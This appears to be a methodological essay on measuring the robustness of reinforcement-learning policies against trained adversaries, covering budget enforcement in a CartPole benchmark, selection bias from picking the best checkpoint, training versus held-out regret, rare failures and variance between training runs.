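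The averages probably combine full recoveries with quick falls. If every failed episode ended by step 20 and every recovery lasted the full 500 steps, the A2C policy would have recovered in about 53 per cent of episodes, PPO2 in 44 per cent and DQN in 4 per cent. An average over 100 such episodes would have a standard error of about 24 points for A2C and PPO2. The 44-point gap between them could then be due to chance, but the gap of almost 200 points between PPO2 and DQN is too large for that.

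A budget can also be too small to distinguish the policies. With a single perturbation, all three might recover almost every time, and their regrets would again be similar, this time near zero. A researcher who doesn't know the useful range in advance can test several budgets and plot L(n), which also shows whether the curves of two policies cross. Two budgets give only one informative point on each curve if one of them is too large to limit the adversary.

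### Problems with the budget-of-five figures

The paper's robustness reward does not strictly enforce the budget. It subtracts 1 for each of the adversary's first five perturbations and 5 for each one after that, but the published algorithm has no line that blocks the extra perturbations. An adversary that topples the pole in eight steps with seven perturbations incurs a penalty of 5 + 10 = 15 and receives a reward of 477. An adversary that stays within the budget receives only 219 against the A2C policy, where it causes a regret of 224, and 457.5 against the DQN policy. Under this reward, the best strategy against all three targets is to break the budget.

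The software may have blocked the extra perturbations without the paper mentioning it. Alternatively, Behzadan and Hsu may have read the regret off the training curve at a point where the adversary was using five perturbations. Their wording for A2C, "the best 5-action indication of convergence", fits the second explanation better. In that case, the three figures may come from adversaries at different stages of learning, and an adversary that had not finished learning would make its target look more robust.

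The adversary is also weaker when the budget binds because it does not know how many perturbations it has left, which matters a great deal when it has only five. It observes only the state and the target's next action, and the paper describes no change to this for the robustness benchmark.

Training is also capped in time steps instead of episodes. At nine steps per episode, 100,000 time steps is about 11,000 episodes, but at 276 steps per episode it is only about 360. The adversary therefore trains for the fewest episodes against the policies that survive longest, so the measurement favors those policies. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by capping training at 25,000 episodes. The best adversaries usually appeared within the first 2,500.

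The budget-of-five figures also come only from training. The procedure calls for N further episodes with the trained adversary, but Behzadan and Hsu publish no such results for either budget. It is therefore unknown whether the trained adversaries would cause the same losses again, or how many perturbations they would use. Without a budget, the average regret against A2C fell by only 3.28 points from training to test because it was already near the ceiling, yet the pole stayed up 38 per cent longer in the test. A regret of 224 is far from both zero and the ceiling, so a test figure could differ from it by much more. The DQN policy would probably still rank last in a test, but the order of A2C and PPO2 might change.

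### In which direction an imperfect adversary errs

The expected regret that a trained adversary causes is a lower bound on the most that any adversary within the budget could cause, so a badly trained adversary makes the target look more robust than it is. An average over a limited number of episodes can exceed the true maximum by chance. Running more episodes reduces this sampling error but does not correct for a weak adversary.

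The error can be very large. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) trains the learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues against a simulated walking robot, using 216 combinations of settings such as learning rates. The robot earned a return of about 4,470 when undisturbed. Most combinations left it with a return between 4,000 and 4,500, for a regret of less than 500. Only one brought the return down to between 1,000 and 2,000, for a regret of roughly 2,500 to 3,500. A researcher who had tried a single combination would most likely have concluded that the robot was robust. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* trains 2,328 attackers against each agent for this reason.

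The measured number of perturbations, unlike the measured regret, can be too high. An adversary that has not learned which perturbations it can skip uses more than necessary, so the policy appears more resilient than it is. This holds only if the adversary causes the maximum loss. An adversary that never interferes uses zero perturbations, and reporting that as a resilience of zero would make the policy look extremely fragile. An adversary that causes a loss of ℓ with n̂ perturbations shows only that n̂ perturbations are enough for a loss of ℓ, so the number means little without the regret.

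Resilience is also harder to learn accurately than regret. Haroon and colleagues trained a DQN adversary that jams the signal from a controller to a machine, so that the machine repeats the last command it received. Their reward combines a penalty for jamming with a bonus for causing a crash. At first they planned a bonus of 1,000, to match the penalty used in the controller's own training. This was at least a hundred times larger than the difference in jamming penalty between jamming all the time and jamming half the time, and the adversary could not learn when jamming was worthwhile. They reduced the bonus to 100. In the CartPole benchmark of Behzadan and Hsu, the final reward is about 490 and the penalty for each perturbation is 1, so the adversary has a much stronger incentive to topple the pole than to save a perturbation.

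An adversary's measured performance can vary considerably between training runs. Haroon and colleagues trained each adversary with three random seeds. Against one CartPole controller, the average jamming time before a crash was 0.545 seconds, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.188 seconds, about a third of the average. Behzadan and Hsu report one number of perturbations per target policy. Their numbers for the DQN and A2C policies differ by about 8 per cent in training and 25 per cent at test, both less than the relative variation across seeds that Haroon and colleagues found.

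The companion paper to the benchmark, *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019), contains an example of the problem. It describes a DQN policy for CartPole trained with a method that makes it try harmful actions more often while it explores. In the resilience test, the adversary converged after about 90,000 iterations against an ordinary DQN policy, but had not converged after 100,000 against the new one. It also caused less regret against the new policy while using more perturbations. Behzadan and Hsu concluded that the new policy was more resilient.

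The new policy may well be more resilient, but an adversary that hasn't finished training would produce the same lower regret and higher number of perturbations against a policy no better than the old one. Slow convergence is not a reliable sign of resilience either. In the benchmark, the adversary took longest to converge against the DQN policy, which Behzadan and Hsu ranked as the least resilient of the three. Slow learning would matter to a defender whose attackers also have to learn by trial and error, but the test would then measure how long an attack takes to find, not how few perturbations it needs. Training the adversary for several times as long would help to show whether the policy is more resilient, because an adversary that is only slow would catch up.

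### Bounds from the other side

A proof can limit how far a trained adversary might fall short of the strongest possible one. Haroon and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of time steps an adversary must jam to crash a controller that balances a pole on a cart. They use a quantity V that measures how far the system is from balance. In a linear approximation of the cart's motion, one jammed step of 0.04 seconds multiplies V by at most 1.23², or about 1.51. From a typical starting position, V has to grow by a factor of about 2.8 to reach the edge of the safe region. Two jammed steps multiply V by at most 2.3 and three by at most 3.5, so an adversary needs at least three to cause a crash.

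Against this controller, their trained adversary caused a crash in every episode, jamming 21.9 steps on average. The minimum number of jammed steps needed to cause a crash is between 3 and about 22. The true minimum may well be closer to 22, since the lower limit assumes the worst possible direction of movement at every step. To cause a crash in at least 95 per cent of episodes, the trained adversary needed 35 jammed steps, while an attack that jams one uninterrupted block from the start needed 30.

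Certification proves that a policy's return cannot fall below a certain value under any attack within the budget. This minimum return gives an upper bound on regret, and the regret caused by a trained adversary gives a lower bound, so the true worst case lies between the two. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes methods that certify the expected total reward, and extends them to a measure that also penalises variation in the reward. These guarantees apply to a policy that receives its observations with random noise added, and to a limit on the total size of the perturbations. They can be combined with an adversary's result only if the adversary attacked the same noisy policy under the same limit.

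### The phrase "loose lower bound"

Behzadan and Hsu acknowledge that training may not find the best adversary, and describe their results as a "loose lower bound" on the target's resilience. Taken literally, this should be an upper bound. Resilience is the smallest number of perturbations that causes the maximum loss, and an imperfect adversary that causes this loss uses at least that many on average. For the A2C policy, the adversary caused a regret of 491.44 with an average of 7.69 perturbations in training, so the smallest number that can cause that regret is at most about 7.69.

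A trained adversary gives a lower bound on a policy's largest possible regret, and therefore an upper bound on its resilience to attack. The phrase "lower bound on resilience" could mislead readers into thinking that the policy is at least as resilient as measured, when it is at most that resilient.

Behzadan and Hsu have a second reason for using the term "lower bound". They assume an adversary that can force any action it chooses, and they describe this worst case as a way to measure a lower bound for resilience. Real attackers sometimes fail to change the target's action, so they would need at least as many perturbations as an optimal attacker that always succeeds. Assuming guaranteed success makes the measured number lower than a real attacker would need, but imperfect training makes it higher than the idealised attacker would need. Without knowing which error is larger, a researcher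 can't treat 6.95 perturbations as either a minimum or a maximum for a real attack on the DQN policy.

The direction of the error matters most when a researcher compares policies. In training, an adversary with a budget of five appeared able to lower the DQN policy's score by at least 462.5 points and the A2C policy's by at least 224. These lower bounds do not prove that A2C is more robust, because a better adversary might lower its score by 470. The ranking is reliable only if both adversaries came about equally close to the best possible attack, and the A2C adversary may have had fewer episodes to learn from.

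Behzadan and Hsu suggest using a trained adversary to test other policies, though they report no results. This would be easy in CartPole because all three adversaries observe the same kind of input. A researcher could run each adversary against each target policy, for nine pairings. If the adversary trained against DQN caused more than 224 points of regret for the A2C policy, the adversary trained against A2C would have been too weak, and the higher regret would replace the old lower bound.

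## Why training figures differ from held-out figures

In the CartPole benchmark, all three policies had higher average regret in training than on held-out episodes. The DQN policy had the lowest average of the three in training but the highest on held-out episodes. Several errors affect a training figure at once, some raising it and others lowering it, so the gap between the training and held-out figures gives only the errors' net effect.

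### Exploration noise and old adversaries

To discover better choices, an adversary that is still learning has to try some it does not currently favour. These exploratory choices usually do less damage than the ones it favours, so the policy's return under attack is higher than it would be against the same adversary without exploration. The training figure therefore understates the regret.

The size of this error depends on the budget. Behzadan and Hsu's adversaries had an exploration probability of 0.02 after the first tenth of training. If that means one random choice in fifty, and half of the random choices match the intended one, about 9 per cent of nine-step episodes contain a mistake. Such a mistake probably delays the fall by only a step or two. With a budget of five perturbations and episodes of 276 steps, an adversary exploring at the same rate makes two or three mistakes per episode,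 and each wasted perturbation uses up a fifth of its budget.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) noted in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that policies tend to score better on Atari games with a small share of random actions than without them. An adversary that benefited from random actions in the same way would cause less regret once the researcher switched off its exploration.

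A second error comes from averaging. Training logs usually show the mean of the most recent episodes, most of which were produced by earlier versions of the adversary. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) gives the default in the widely used library Stable-Baselines3 as 100 episodes, which are on average about 50 episodes old. If the adversary's regret is rising by one point per episode, the log is about 50 points too low. If its regret is falling, the log is too high.

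A narrower window reduces the lag but makes the average noisier. The same window covers more of the training when episodes are longer. A window of 100 episodes takes 900 time steps against a target that survives nine steps, and 27,600 against one that survives 276. The latter is more than a quarter of the 100,000 steps that Behzadan and Hsu allowed. A windowed average therefore tends to lag most against the policies that resist longest, which makes them look even more robust.

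### Reused episodes and a changing target

The adversary learned from the same episodes that appear in the training log. Suppose a pole happens to start with a lean, the adversary interferes at step 3, and the pole falls at once. The update makes interference at step 3 more likely, although the lean partly caused the fall. An average over these episodes then overstates the updated adversary's regret, because it includes the effect of a starting position that happened to favor the adversary. The error shrinks as the number of episodes used for each update grows.

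When regret is measured on the agent's own training episodes instead, it tends to come out too low, because the agent's updates favour actions that happened to go well and so these episodes tend to overstate its return. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* reweights such episodes to train its agents, but uses separately trained attackers for the final test.

In co-training, the target policy changes as well, and the logged regret can be too low or too high. Suppose the agent's nominal return was 300 when last measured and has since risen to 360. If its attacked return is now 200, the logged regret is 100, but the true regret is 160. If the agent had got worse instead, the logged regret would be too high.

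The target's exploration also makes training figures differ from held-out ones. Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025), in *NFQ2.0*, trained policies to balance a pole on a physical cart. When about one action in twenty was random, the pole fell regularly during 20-second training runs, even with policies that kept it up for several minutes without noise. A researcher who subtracts a noisy attacked return from a noise-free nominal one would count such falls as damage by the adversary.

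*UACER* (2025), a method for co-training an agent with an adversary, separates progress checks from the final measurement. During training, the researchers test the agent's robustness every five alternating iterations and measure stability by how much its performance drops from one test to the next. For the final figure, they freeze the agent and train a new adversary against it.

### The highest of fifty readings

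The largest upward error often comes from how researchers choose which checkpoint to report. Adversary training produces many checkpoints, and researchers naturally keep the one with the highest regret and report that regret. Stopping training when regret peaks causes the same error.

Suppose a researcher saves 50 checkpoints of an adversary, and every one of them has a true regret of exactly 200. The researcher measures each on 100 episodes. If the regret of single episodes has a standard deviation of 200, each average has a standard error of 200/√100 = 20. Some readings land at 185 and others at 215 by chance. The largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest reading averages

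200 + 2.25 × 20 = 245

In about 97 per cent of such experiments, the highest reading is above 230, even though all the checkpoints are equally good. The bias in the highest reading grows slowly with the number of checkpoints and is proportional to the standard error, so running four times as many episodes per checkpoint halves it.

| Checkpoints compared | Average highest reading, 100 episodes each | Average highest reading, 400 episodes each |
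|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 223 | 212 |
| 10 | 231 | 215 |
| 50 | 245 | 222 |
| 200 | 255 | 227 |
| 1,000 | 265 | 232 |

To see what removes the bias, write the reading of checkpoint i as its true regret plus an error:

mᵢ = ρᵢ + eᵢ

If the researcher fixes checkpoint i in advance, its error averages zero. But the checkpoint b with the highest reading is likely to have a large positive error, so e_b averages more than zero. When the researcher runs checkpoint b on fresh episodes, the new reading is ρ_b + e′_b. The new error averages zero because it played no part in the choice of b. In the example, the fresh reading averages 200.

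The rule is therefore to select a checkpoint on one set of episodes, measure its regret on another, and report only the second measurement. This takes little extra computation, since evaluating the 50 checkpoints took 5,000 episodes and another 400 for the winner would give its regret with a standard error of 10. But if a researcher dislikes the second figure and picks a different checkpoint, the second set has been used for selection too, and the new checkpoint has to be measured on a third.

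Re-measuring gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen checkpoint's regret, but that checkpoint may not be the strongest one. Suppose 49 checkpoints have a true regret of 200 and one has 220. With a standard error of 20, the strongest checkpoint has the highest reading only about one time in eight. The re-measured regret therefore averages about 203, which is 17 points below that of the strongest adversary. More episodes in the selection stage would reduce this gap, but more episodes in the second stage would not.

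*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the same kind of loss for hyperparameters, settings such as learning rates that a researcher fixes before training. The researchers estimated the best setting in each environment from 250 runs per setting. They then repeatedly drew a few of those runs, picked the setting that looked best, and calculated how far its true performance fell short of the best setting's. With ten or fewer runs per setting, which is common in published work, tuning separately for each environment gave a bias several times larger than choosing one setting for all environments.

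An adversary's hyperparameters also need separate tuning and testing. Fresh episodes are enough to test a claim about one trained adversary, but a claim about a way of training adversaries requires training new ones with new random seeds, because a setting may have won through a lucky training run. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that the best settings can depend strongly on the seeds used for tuning, and recommended separate seeds for tuning and testing. They also observed that papers rarely report which seeds were used for which purpose. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) uses 4 seeds for tuning and 10 new ones for its reported results.

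The bias matters most when the candidates' scores are close. In the walking-robot experiment of the previous section, the strongest and the typical adversary differed by thousands of points, which is more than selection bias could plausibly produce. But selection bias could easily produce a gap of 40 points between two policies if the researcher tried 200 adversaries against one and 5 against the other. The same bias affects a search through many environments for the one with the highest regret.

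### Earlier warnings about best scores

Machado and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the highest score seen in training is a biased estimate of an agent's best performance, and that a second, independent evaluation avoids the bias. After DQN's success, many Atari papers had followed its protocol, which tested the policy regularly during training and reported the best version. DQN's developers ran new episodes with that version before reporting its score, but it was still tempting to report the highest score from training instead.

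Machado and colleagues also object that even an unbiased best score does not measure stability. In the game Centipede, one learning algorithm reached a high score early and then lost it, while DQN peaked much lower but kept more of what it had learned. They preferred to report the average of the last 100 training episodes, since they wanted to reward agents that perform well while learning. That makes sense for judging a learning algorithm, but it is a poor way to measure regret, which is meant to show how much damage a finished adversary can do.

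*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) showed that the choice of evaluation protocol could reverse a published comparison. The comparison used a benchmark of 26 Atari games in which each agent gets only 100,000 steps of play. The published score for an algorithm called CURL was its best result over 10 evaluations during training, but it was compared with the final score of an older algorithm, DER. When scored the same way as CURL, DER did far better than CURL's reported score. The paper's own experiment, with 100 runs of each algorithm, strongly supported DER as the better of the two.

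A second case closely resembles the fifty identical checkpoints. The SUNRISE results came from trying eight hyperparameter configurations on each game, with three runs each, and keeping the best configuration for each game. Agarwal and colleagues gave DER a dummy hyperparameter, a setting that changed nothing, and picked the best of its eight values in the same way. This reproduced much of SUNRISE's apparent improvement over DER.

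The highest measured regret can overstate the harm an attacker would cause, even though a real attacker would also choose the strongest adversary. An attacker may well pick the checkpoint with a measured regret of 245, but that checkpoint causes a regret of 200 in use. Agarwal and colleagues answer a similar argument for running an algorithm N times and keeping the best result. They point out that this procedure is itself an algorithm with random results, and one maximum is a single sample of it.

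### How well training estimates follow the true return

In an October 2026 study, Echevarrieta and colleagues trained policies with PPO on seven simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft and making robots walk, with 30 random seeds per task. They compared the training estimates with more accurate estimates of true return, which they obtained by running every policy produced during each run from the same 500 starting states.

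They then compared three ways of choosing which policy to keep. The first keeps the last policy. The second keeps the policy with the highest average over the latest 50 training episodes. The third, validation, pauses training at intervals to run the current policy for 5 separate episodes, and keeps the policy with the highest average. They limited validation to about 20 per cent of the computing time used for learning. To make the comparison fair, they judged validation against the best policy that training could have reached with that extra time.

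The training estimates were smoother than the true return and often climbed steadily while the true return went up and down. Some drops showed up late, and others barely at all. The validation estimates followed the true return closely, including when it fell. Averaging over more training episodes did not fix the training estimates, and on two of the tasks it increased their error because the extra episodes came from increasingly outdated policies. Even a handful of validation episodes gave a closer estimate than any of the training windows.

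A few episodes are enough to rank policies that differ a lot. Echevarrieta and colleagues ranked policies on 500 starting states and on smaller, independent sets, then compared the rankings using a rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order. With 5 starting states, the correlation averaged between 0.84 and 0.98, depending on the task. With 100, it was at least 0.97 on every task.

The effect on the final choice of policy was smaller than the effect on the curves. Each choice was scored from 0, for the worst policy seen so far, to 1, for the best, and training was split into early, middle and late phases. Validation had a median score of at least 0.75 in all 21 combinations of task and phase, and each of the other two methods did in 20. In head-to-head comparisons, the policy chosen by validation was better about 66 per cent of the time. Validation's advantage was greatest when performance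 had fallen far below its earlier peak. In those cases it won 92 per cent of its comparisons with the training-based choice, compared with 75 per cent when performance had fallen little.

Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to regret. It had no adversary, although training an adversary against a frozen policy is the same kind of learning problem. It also used PPO, which learns only from recent episodes, while a DQN adversary learns from a store of old ones, so the DQN adversary's errors may look different. The 66 per cent may slightly overstate the performance of validation, because Echevarrieta and colleagues chose the validation method's settings from 24 combinations and the training-based method's from 6, using the same runs on which they compared the methods.

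Validation serves only to select a policy. The winning policy's average over 5 episodes is the highest of many noisy averages, so reporting it would overstate the policy's return. Echevarrieta and colleagues avoided this by judging every choice on the 500 separate starting states.

Lange and colleagues ran into the problem on hardware, where extra episodes take real time. Their task is harder than the standard CartPole because the pole starts hanging and the policy has to swing it up before balancing it. After each training episode, they ran the current policy once without random actions. The best single evaluation in any run was of a policy from episode 74, which brought the pole under control in 59 steps.

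Lange and colleagues then gave policy 74 and four later policies five longer evaluations each, lasting up to four minutes. Policy 74 now needed 75.6 steps on average. Policy 134 needed 71.4 and held the pole closer to upright, with an average deviation of 1.24 degrees against 1.68, and they judged it the best. Policy 105 had looked fine in its single evaluation but dropped the pole in several of the longer ones.

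Selection bias explains only part of the change from 59 to 75.6 steps. The longer evaluations started with the pole almost still, whereas the single ones began wherever the last training episode had left it, sometimes already swinging. The pause for learning also grew longer as data accumulated, so the pole was swinging less when later policies were tested, which made their starts harder. Since policy 134 was the best of five candidates, its figures are probably slightly too favorable as well. Testing it on a third set of episodes would measure by how much.

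### How new the held-out episodes are

Held-out episodes can differ from training episodes in their random seeds, starting states or environment, and each of these differences tests something different.

New seeds are the mildest change from training to held-out episodes. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* uses them, with twenty episodes per evaluation. Drawing new episodes from the same distribution removes selection bias and the effect of reused episodes, but it does not show whether the regret would be the same under other conditions. If a game always starts in the same state and has no randomness, new seeds may change nothing, and a hundred episodes could all be identical.

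The nominal and attacked runs should share each new seed, but they can still start from different states without anyone noticing. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an experiment in which the whole program uses one random number generator. Two agents with networks of different sizes draw different numbers of random values during initialization, so the environment gives them different starting states under the same seed. An adversary's network could cause the same mismatch between an attacked run and its nominal run. Using separate generators for the environment and the learner prevents this mismatch.

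New starting states, which can lie outside the range covered in training, show whether an adversary's success depends on a familiar opening. Lange and colleagues found that several policies seemed terrible only because their evaluation started close to the end of the track. From other positions, they did about as well as neighbouring policies. The researcher also has to measure the nominal return from the new states. Machado and colleagues note that an agent that joins a game of Pong late can no longer score the full 21 points, so subtracting its attacked return from a full-game nominal return would inflate the regret.

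Testing from new starting states can still fail to detect a learner that has memorised what to do. Machado and colleagues tested a program called the Brute, which stores the sequences of moves it has tried and repeats the best one. They note that such programs still do well after a random start, because the game is predictable from then on. So they introduced "sticky actions", which give each step a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous move instead of the chosen one. On the game Asterix, the Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. An adversary facing a predictable target in a predictable game could likewise memorise when to interfere, and its regret on new seeds would then be a poor guide to its regret in a less predictable game.

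New environment settings change the task. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) trains agents under default physical parameters, first without attacks and then with them, and tests them over a wide range of other parameters. In Mountain Car, where a car has to climb out of a valley, the gain from adversarial training was most notable when the engine had just enough power, and the car reached the goal easily when it had power to spare. Researchers can also hold out whole tasks. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* tunes its settings on two of five related tasks and uses them on all five.

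Regret is hardest to interpret when it is measured in a new environment. If a longer pole makes CartPole harder, the policy's returns with and without the adversary both fall, and regret may shrink because the policy has less return to lose. The adversary was also trained under the old physics, so low regret may mean only that its attack works poorly under the new physics. Distinguishing this from real robustness requires an adversary trained in the new environment.

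## What an average over a fixed number of episodes hides

Testing on held-out episodes removes many of the errors described in the previous section, but researchers usually still reduce those episodes to one number, the mean regret over 100 or so. Two invented policies show what that number can leave out. Both have a nominal return of 480. Under the same adversary, policy A loses 10 points in 98 per cent of episodes and all 480 in the other 2 per cent, while policy B loses 30 points every time:

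mean regret of A = 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 480 = 19.4

mean regret of B = 30

A is the more robust policy by mean regret. This is the right comparison if only the total number of points matters, as in a game with many rounds. But if a return of zero means a crashed drone, most operators would rather lose 30 points on every flight than crash one flight in fifty. Averaging over more episodes would not show this difference, because it would only bring the two averages closer to 19.4 and 30.

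Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary cooking robots that have the same expected return. One makes a superb breakfast on 85 per cent of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest, and the other makes a plainer breakfast every day. The paper proposes scoring a policy by its average return minus α times the spread of its returns, where the user picks α. It measures spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of a return from the median return, because a few unusual episodes barely affect it.

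For the same reason, it misses policy A's failures. More than half of A's episodes have a regret of exactly 10, so the median absolute deviation is zero, as it is for B. The standard deviation is about 66 for A and zero for B. If the standard deviation is used as the measure of spread, B scores higher than A once α exceeds about 0.16. The next section covers statistics computed only from the worst episodes, which separate the two policies more directly.

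### Failures that never appear in the sample

The chance that policy A gets through 20 episodes without a total loss is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, and for 100 episodes it is still about 13 per cent. In a sample with no total loss, every episode has a regret of 10, so the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is zero. The standard error computed from that sample would also be zero, making the result look perfectly certain.

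A sample of 20 episodes can't produce a mean near policy A's true value of 19.4, because the mean is 10 with no failures and 33.5, which is worse than B's, with one. Two researchers who each ran 20 episodes could therefore rank the policies in opposite orders without either making a mistake. With 100 episodes, A's mean exceeds B's only if A fails five or more times, which happens about 5 per cent of the time.

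A clean sample does limit how often failures can occur. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in N independent episodes is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, gives the bound as 13.9 per cent after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8 per cent after 50. After 100 it is just under 3 per cent, so ruling out A's failure rate of 2 per cent takes more than 100 clean episodes; it takes 149.

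The bound on the failure rate also gives a bound on mean regret. If A loses all 480 points when it fails, a failure rate of p gives a mean regret of 10 + 470p. The mean regret could then be as high as 75 after 20 clean episodes and as high as 24 after 100, although both samples have a mean of 10.

When some failures appear, an exact calculation based on the binomial distribution replaces the rule of three. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use it to decide whether to accept a policy from an outside vendor. They test the policy under random noise instead of an adversary. With two failures in 100 episodes, for example, the true failure rate could be as high as 6.2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. They reject the usual interval based on the normal distribution because it is unreliable for rates close to 0 or 1.

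They also bound the mean return itself. If every return lies between a and b, then with confidence 1 − δ

true mean ≥ sample mean − (b − a)√(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

This holds for any distribution of returns, including one with rare disasters, but the margin is wide. For CartPole returns between 0 and 500, 100 episodes give a margin of 61 points at 95 per cent confidence. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 3,750 episodes.

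All these calculations assume independent episodes. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may share a setup or an operator. In a game without randomness, N is 1 no matter how many episodes the researcher runs. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026) handles a milder case of dependence in Craftax, a survival game with generated worlds. The researchers played each of 1,024 worlds ten times and averaged the ten returns from each world before computing the standard error, so they counted 1,024 independent observations rather than 10,240.

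### Episodes and steps

A successful attack often ends the episode early. If one policy's episodes last 10 steps and another's last 500, then 100 episodes contain 1,000 steps for the first and 50,000 for the second. In Behzadan and Hsu's CartPole test with a budget of five perturbations, episode lengths differed about sevenfold between the DQN and A2C policies.

This happens only in tasks where failure stops the episode. In *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), an episode with a walking or hopping robot that can lose its balance ends early if the torso leaves a permitted range of heights or angles. Episodes with HalfCheetah, a running robot, and Reacher, an arm on a fixed base, always run to full length.

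Researchers sometimes divide the return by the number of steps to make such runs comparable. Suppose a policy lasts T steps and earns r points per step without the adversary, and lasts T′ steps and earns r′ per step with it. Then

regret per episode = T·r − T′·r′

regret per step = r − r′

Regret per episode and regret per step can rank attacks in opposite orders. For example, a hypothetical robot earns 5 points per step for 1,000 steps. One attack makes it fall at step 100 but doesn't slow it down before then, so the regret is 4,500 per episode and zero per step. A second attack slows the robot to 1 point per step without making it fall, so the regret is 4,000 per episode and 4 per step. In CartPole, every step earns one point, so the regret per step is always zero.

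Rewriting the first formula shows where the loss comes from:

regret per episode = (T − T′)·r + T′·(r − r′)

The first term is the reward lost because the episode ended early, and the second is the reward lost while it was still running. The falling robot's entire loss of 4,500 is in the first term, and the slowed robot's entire loss of 4,000 is in the second. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) tests recommendation policies on 100 episodes at a time, where an episode ends when the simulated user disengages or after 30 steps. It reports the mean episode length and the reward per step alongside the return, which provides the figures needed for this split.

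Reward per step is the total reward divided by the total number of steps. It almost hides rare failures that end an episode early, because short episodes contribute few steps. Suppose the robot runs normally in 98 episodes, and in the other two it falls at step 10 and earns nothing. The mean regret per episode is 100, but the regret per step is 0.001.

Steps also differ in length between tasks. In CRAX, one step lasts 0.05 seconds for the four-legged Ant and 0.008 seconds for the one-legged Hopper, so the same loss per second is about six times as large per step for the Ant.

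Ending an episode early can even look like an improvement. If the reward is −1 per step and the undisturbed agent needs 200 steps to finish, an adversary that crashes it at step 20 raises its return from −200 to −20, for a regret of −180. GS and colleagues describe a similar loophole in safety testing, where an agent can avoid every safety violation by ending each episode immediately. They prevent this by counting an episode as a failure if the agent either misses its goal or exceeds the limit on violations.

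Policy A's 2 per cent failure rate also applies only to episodes of the length tested. If the risk is constant over time, an operator who runs A for 20 times as long under the same attack has a 33 per cent chance of a total loss.

### Variation between training runs

So far the policy and the adversary have been fixed, and only the episodes have varied at random. The standard error of the mean regret is then s_ep/√N, where s_ep is the standard deviation of regret between episodes and N is the number of episodes. Running ten times as many episodes cuts this error to about a third. But researchers often want to know how robust a training method is, and the same method produces a different policy with each new random seed.

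With K training runs and N test episodes for each, the variance of the overall mean is

variance = s_run²/K + s_ep²/(KN)

where s_run is the standard deviation of the true mean regret between runs. The number of episodes appears only in the second term, so no amount of testing can bring the variance below s_run²/K. The table gives the standard error for s_run = 50 and s_ep = 200.

| Training runs | 10 episodes per run | 100 episodes per run | 1,000 episodes per run |
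|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6 | 53.9 | 50.4 |
| 5 | 36.1 | 24.1 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 25.5 | 17.0 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 18.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

With five runs, going from 100 to 1,000 episodes per run lowers the standard error only from 24.1 to 22.5. Twenty runs of 10 episodes each give a standard error of 18.0 with 200 episodes in total instead of 5,000. But the extra runs usually take much more compute than the extra episodes, and measuring regret may require training a separate adversary for each one. The same formula applies to one frozen policy attacked by several separately trained adversaries, a case covered in the section on the choice of adversary.

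The formula comes from an earlier study of ordinary returns, without an adversary. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained an agent to control simulated bodies from camera images. They chose the five tasks with the highest relative variance and estimated both parts of the variance from ten runs with ten episodes each. The table converts their variances into standard deviations and standard errors.

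| Task | Standard deviation between runs | Standard deviation between episodes | Standard error, 10 runs × 10 episodes | Standard error, 10 runs × 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 283 | 44 | 89.6 | 89.5 |
| Hopper | 99 | 21 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| Finger | 235 | 379 | 83.4 | 75.3 |
| Acrobot | 76 | 106 | 26.1 | 24.1 |
| Reacher | 188 | 420 | 72.7 | 60.8 |

Even on Reacher, where episodes varied most, running ten times as many episodes lowered the standard error by only 16 per cent. On Walker, it lowered the standard error by about a tenth of a point.

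Much of Walker's variation came from a few runs, out of 40 in a larger experiment, that failed early and never learned to walk. Rare failures can be missed among training runs as well as among episodes. If one run in ten fails, a set of five runs contains no failure 59 per cent of the time. Bjorck and colleagues traced many of the failed runs to unstable networks. Fixing this cut Walker's standard deviation between runs from 350 to 6. After such a fix, episodes become the main source of error again. If s_run were 5 instead of 50 in the invented example, increasing the number of episodes from 100 to 1,000 would lower the standard error from 9.2 to 3.6.

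### Newer measurements

In *Memory or a Clock?* (October 2026), Reveron-Fonseca separated the two sources of variation more carefully. He trained two kinds of agent to find a red ball in a small maze, with 30 random seeds for each, and then replayed every trained agent three more times on the same 64 test mazes. Chance in the replays accounted for 25 per cent of the seed-to-seed variation in the gap between the two agents. Detecting a true gap of 5 percentage points in success rate would take 43 seeds with one evaluation per run and 36 with three.

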